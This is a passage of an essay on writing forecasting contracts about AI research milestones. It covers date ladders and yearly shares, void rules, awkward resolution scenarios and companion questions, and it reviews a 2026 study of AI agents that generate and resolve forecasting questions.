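As a date ladder, the question has five contracts, with deadlines on 1 January of each year from 2028 to 2032. Each contract pays $1 if the date of arrival falls on or after 1 January 2027 and before its deadline. The exchange pays Yes as soon as the register shows a qualifying run from that period. Otherwise it pays No on the 30 June after the deadline.

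For a year-of-arrival contract, the exchange lists one share for each year from 2027 to 2031 and one for "2032 or later, or never". The share that covers the date of arrival pays $1 once no earlier run is still waiting for a result. Every January, the exchange splits the last share in two. On 1 January 2028, for example, someone with one share in "2032 or later, or never" receives one share in 2032 and one in "2033 or later, or never". The final split, in 2056, creates a share for "2061 or later, or never". If no system has qualified by the end of 2060, that share pays $1 on 30 June 2061, whatever happens afterward.

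The "never" rule substitutes a distant date for never, so traders face a very long wait. If money earns 5% a year elsewhere, a dollar guaranteed in June 2061 is worth about 19 cents in January 2027. The yearly split helps a little, because someone who thinks the milestone will never arrive can sell each new yearly share as it appears.

The void rule uses average prices because the exchange may not hold enough money to refund what the current owners paid. If one trader buys Yes for 20 cents and another buys No for 80 cents, the exchange holds a dollar. If the first trader then sells Yes to a third for 50 cents, refunding the two current owners would cost $1.30.

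The limit on attempts reduces the role of luck without removing it. Suppose a system has a 60% chance of passing each project, independently of the others. It would pass 15 or more out of 20 in 13% of runs. But if five developers each entered two such systems in a year, the chance that at least one would qualify would be 74%. Lagerros and Goldhaber acknowledge that the best score on a benchmark tends to exaggerate progress, and they had no good general solution.

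A stricter rule could require a system to pass again on another sealed set of 20 projects. The chance that at least one of the ten weak systems qualifies would then fall to 15%, while a system that passes 85% of projects on average would still qualify 87% of the time. The second set would double the cost of the test.

### Six awkward scenarios

A writer can check a rule by inventing awkward cases before anyone trades. In each row below, no other system has qualified.

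| What happens | Date ladder | Yearly shares |
|---|---|---|
| A system finishes on 29 December 2028, and the Organizer publishes its pass on 20 February 2029. | Yes for 1 January 2029 and later deadlines, No for 2028 | 2028 pays |
| A system passes 14 of 20 projects in November 2029. In March 2030 the Organizer removes two of the projects it failed, because nobody could complete them as written. | 14 of 18 is 78%, so Yes for 1 January 2030 and later deadlines, No for earlier ones | 2029 pays |
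| In June 2030 a system passes 15 of 20, but it hired a freelance statistician to check one of the 15. | That project fails, which leaves 70%. The last two contracts stay open | Shares for 2030 and later stay open |
| In 2029 a company announces that an internal model has passed the company's own copy of the test. The model passes an official run in March 2031. | No up to 1 January 2031, Yes for 1 January 2032 | 2031 pays |
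| By 2030 most experts think AI could pass, but no developer enters until 2034. The first system to enter passes. | No for all five deadlines | 2034 pays |
| The Organizer and the university both close on 1 May 2030, and nobody replaces them. | No for the first three deadlines. The last two are void and pay their average price from April | 2027 to 2029 pay nothing. The other shares are void and divide the dollar according to their April prices |

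The freelancer would probably cause the angriest dispute. Human researchers often ask statisticians for help, so a trader could argue that hiring one is part of doing research. But clause 6 is clear, and clause 10 lets the judges consider the purpose only if the wording is unclear.

The fifth scenario is worse because the rule gives a clear answer that defeats the rule's purpose. As with Angry Birds, five No resolutions would look like evidence of slow progress when nobody had taken the test. The yearly contract would eventually pay out, but for a date about four years too late.

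A question in Lagerros and Goldhaber's database offers a possible remedy. The question is whether a neural network will score at least 70% on a high-school mathematics exam by 2021. It resolves Yes if someone credibly reports that score on a set of problems that DeepMind published in 2019. It also resolves Yes if a council of experts thinks it 95% likely that a competent lab could build such a model if it tried, or is 95% confident that a result on another benchmark is equally impressive. With a similar council provision, the research contract could resolve Yes in 2030 without a run. The drawback is that traders would have to predict what the council will think, and experts who are only 80% sure would still have to answer No.

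The sixth scenario shows why the void rule has such a short waiting period. If the rule required the test to be unavailable for two years, the exchange would pay No on the 1 January 2031 contract in June 2031, even though nobody had been able to take the test since May 2030.

### Questions to ask alongside

Neither contract records a near miss. A by-date contract would resolve as No whether the best score was 14 out of 20 or two out of 20. The writer can add a question about a measured value on a fixed date: "What is the highest percentage of Research Set 1.0 that any system will pass in an official run ending by 31 December 2029?" The rule would need an outcome for "no official runs", and a second question could ask how many official runs there will be by that date. Together, the answers would show whether a No meant that systems had failed or that nobody had entered.

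A measured value can also replace an event that is too vague to judge. Instead of "When will the United States collapse?", Metaculus suggests asking what score the country will get in the Freedom in the World report for 2050. That question will have an answer as long as the report still exists. The *Long list of AI questions* contains both forms for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. One question asks when a model will get the maximum score, and another asks how much the best score will rise between 2023 and the end of 2027. The first may never resolve if a few exam questions are faulty, but the second will still measure most of the progress.

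Readers can also check the forecasts against each other. If forecasters give a 30% chance that the best score on Research Set 1.0 will be at least 75% by the end of 2029, the contract for 1 January 2030 should cost about 30 cents, aside from the effects of waiting for the payout.

Another kind of companion question asks which of two events will come first. Lagerros and Goldhaber give the example of whether world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This is a more precise version of "Will there be a slow take-off?", meaning whether AI will transform the economy gradually or suddenly. The order matters more than the dates because a gradual change would give people time to prepare.

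The price of such a question contains no information about speed. If one event has a constant hazard rate a and the other has b, the chance that the first comes first is

a / (a + b)

The probability that the event with the higher rate comes first is two-thirds whether the rates are 2% and 1% a year or 40% and 20%. So a question about order works best next to a date ladder (the same question asked for several deadlines) for at least one of the events.

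A question about which of two events comes first needs criteria for both events, and a rule for ties and for the case where neither happens. For example, the Manifold market *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* resolves each listed event Yes if it happens before a company releases an AI that scores above 95% on a definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues. They scored GPT-5 at 58%. To count, an AI has to be available to outside customers, and either Hendrycks and colleagues or a third party using comparable methods has to announce its score within six months of its release.

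The six months leave the outcome uncertain for a while. If a listed event happened in May, a company might already have released the winning model in March, and nobody would know until the score came out in August. Another listed event was American unemployment above 10% "for any reason". A copy saved on 1 November 2025 shows the market at 48%, with seven traders. A recession unrelated to AI could resolve it Yes, so a high price could mean that traders expected AI to destroy jobs or that they thought AGI was a long way off.

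### Long rules or a short statement of purpose?

The invented contract has eleven clauses and will still miss something. A much shorter rule might count the milestone as reached when AI can do a month of research without human help, "in the judges' opinion". *Systematizing Epistemics*, a forum post about resolving forecasts, compares this choice to one in accounting. American accounting tries to cover every case with detailed rules, but people keep finding ways around them. International accounting relies more on general principles, which adapt better to new tricks but require more trust in the accountant.

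The post illustrates the comparison with H.R. 2280, an American bill about buying guns on behalf of other people. A question on whether Democrats will pass that bill with 51 Senate votes is clear. But it would resolve No if Congress put the same restrictions into a different bill. A question about "a bill such as H.R. 2280" is closer to what readers care about, but someone has to decide which bills are similar enough.

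Extra precision can make a question worse. If a data source might disappear, a writer could specify that its last published value will count. That would prevent arguments, but the question might resolve to an old number that everyone knows is wrong. Specifying "the best published estimate" instead would require some judgment but would usually give a better answer.

The post proposed that the purpose should decide between readings when the wording is ambiguous, but shouldn't change the outcome when the wording is clear. A reader replied that people disagree about what is clear, and that a flexible approach is hard to use outside a small group of like-minded people. The same reader had become much less comfortable using Polymarket after it, in their opinion, changed the criteria of its market on an American election.

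Long rules can also mislead traders who read only the title. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* describes a Kalshi market on American government debt whose detailed rule didn't match its title, and many traders lost real money. A commenter on it thought that most Manifold markets were far too vague, but that many people would stop writing questions if they had to make them as precise as those on Metaculus.

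When strangers bet real money, the long rule is safer. A vague rule gives the judges more power and the losing side more reason to suspect them. A statement of purpose is still worth including for cases nobody foresaw, as in clause 10. The title should also describe only what the rule measures. "Will an AI pass 75% of Research Set 1.0 before 2029?" is duller than "Will AI automate research before 2029?", but the second title would attract traders who wanted to bet on something else. Eleven clauses are unnecessary for a private bet between friends or a play-money market that closes next month.

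### Can software write the questions?

Much of this checking is tedious, and language models can now do some of it. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, built a system that writes and resolves questions, and gave it 2,500 news articles and company forecasts. One AI agent searched the web and proposed questions, and another added definitions, dates and sources. Further agents checked whether each question was worth forecasting, whether it was ambiguous and whether an AI could find the answer. The system kept 1,499 of the 14,073 questions it drafted.

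The instructions for these agents resemble the advice of human question writers. One agent has to estimate whether ten people who looked at the question and the source would agree on the outcome. Another is instructed to replace a vague event with a measurable part of it, such as ten missiles within 24 hours instead of a "war". The instructions generally advise against asking whether one event will happen before another.

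All the questions were due to resolve between October and December 2025. In January 2026, three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answers, and one running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was used when their answers differed. An expert forecaster then resolved 100 of the questions by hand, taking an average of 13 minutes on each.

| | Found in the 100 questions | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
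|---|---|---|---|
| Question should have been annulled | 3 | 3.9% | 1.1% to 8.4% |
| System resolved it wrongly | 4 | 4.9% | 1.6% to 9.8% |

The estimated rates are slightly higher than the raw counts because Bosse and colleagues started from the assumption that every rate was equally likely. They compare the 3.9% favorably with Metaculus, which has annulled about 8% of its questions. But 8% is inside the interval, and the system could throw away any question that looked difficult, so this is weak evidence that it writes better questions than people do. Other experts were harsher. They rated 12 of 149 questions, or 8.1%, as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. (The paper's counts for the three ratings add up to 159. The percentages suggest that 112 questions were acceptable, not 122 as printed.)

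Three questions had to be annulled because the data needed to resolve them was unavailable. A government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the sources named in the other two didn't publish the necessary figures. A question writer could catch the second problem by trying to resolve the question with current data before opening it.

The resolving agents rarely annulled questions, even when they should have. If 3.9% of all 1,499 questions needed annulling, the system should have annulled about 58, but it annulled only five. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled none, since they tended to accept search results without checking whether the rule allowed that source. This would be a serious fault in a judge for AI milestones, because the company that built the model is often the first to report a success.

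The agents also had trouble confirming that something obscure had not happened. The Gemini agents got a question about whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list wrong because the answer was in a database rather than in the news. An AI milestone can be just as obscure if a lab reports it deep in a technical document. The invented contract avoids this problem by relying on a public register of official runs, so a judge can confirm a No by reading one page.

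These error rates come from questions that lasted less than three months, and none of the twelve topic groups was about AI progress. When a question stays open longer, its source has more time to disappear. If 1% of questions lost their source every three months, as happened to one of the 100 during the shutdown, 18% would lose it within five years. One case is too few to estimate the rate, but software that writes good questions about next month's news may still write poor ones about events in 2032.
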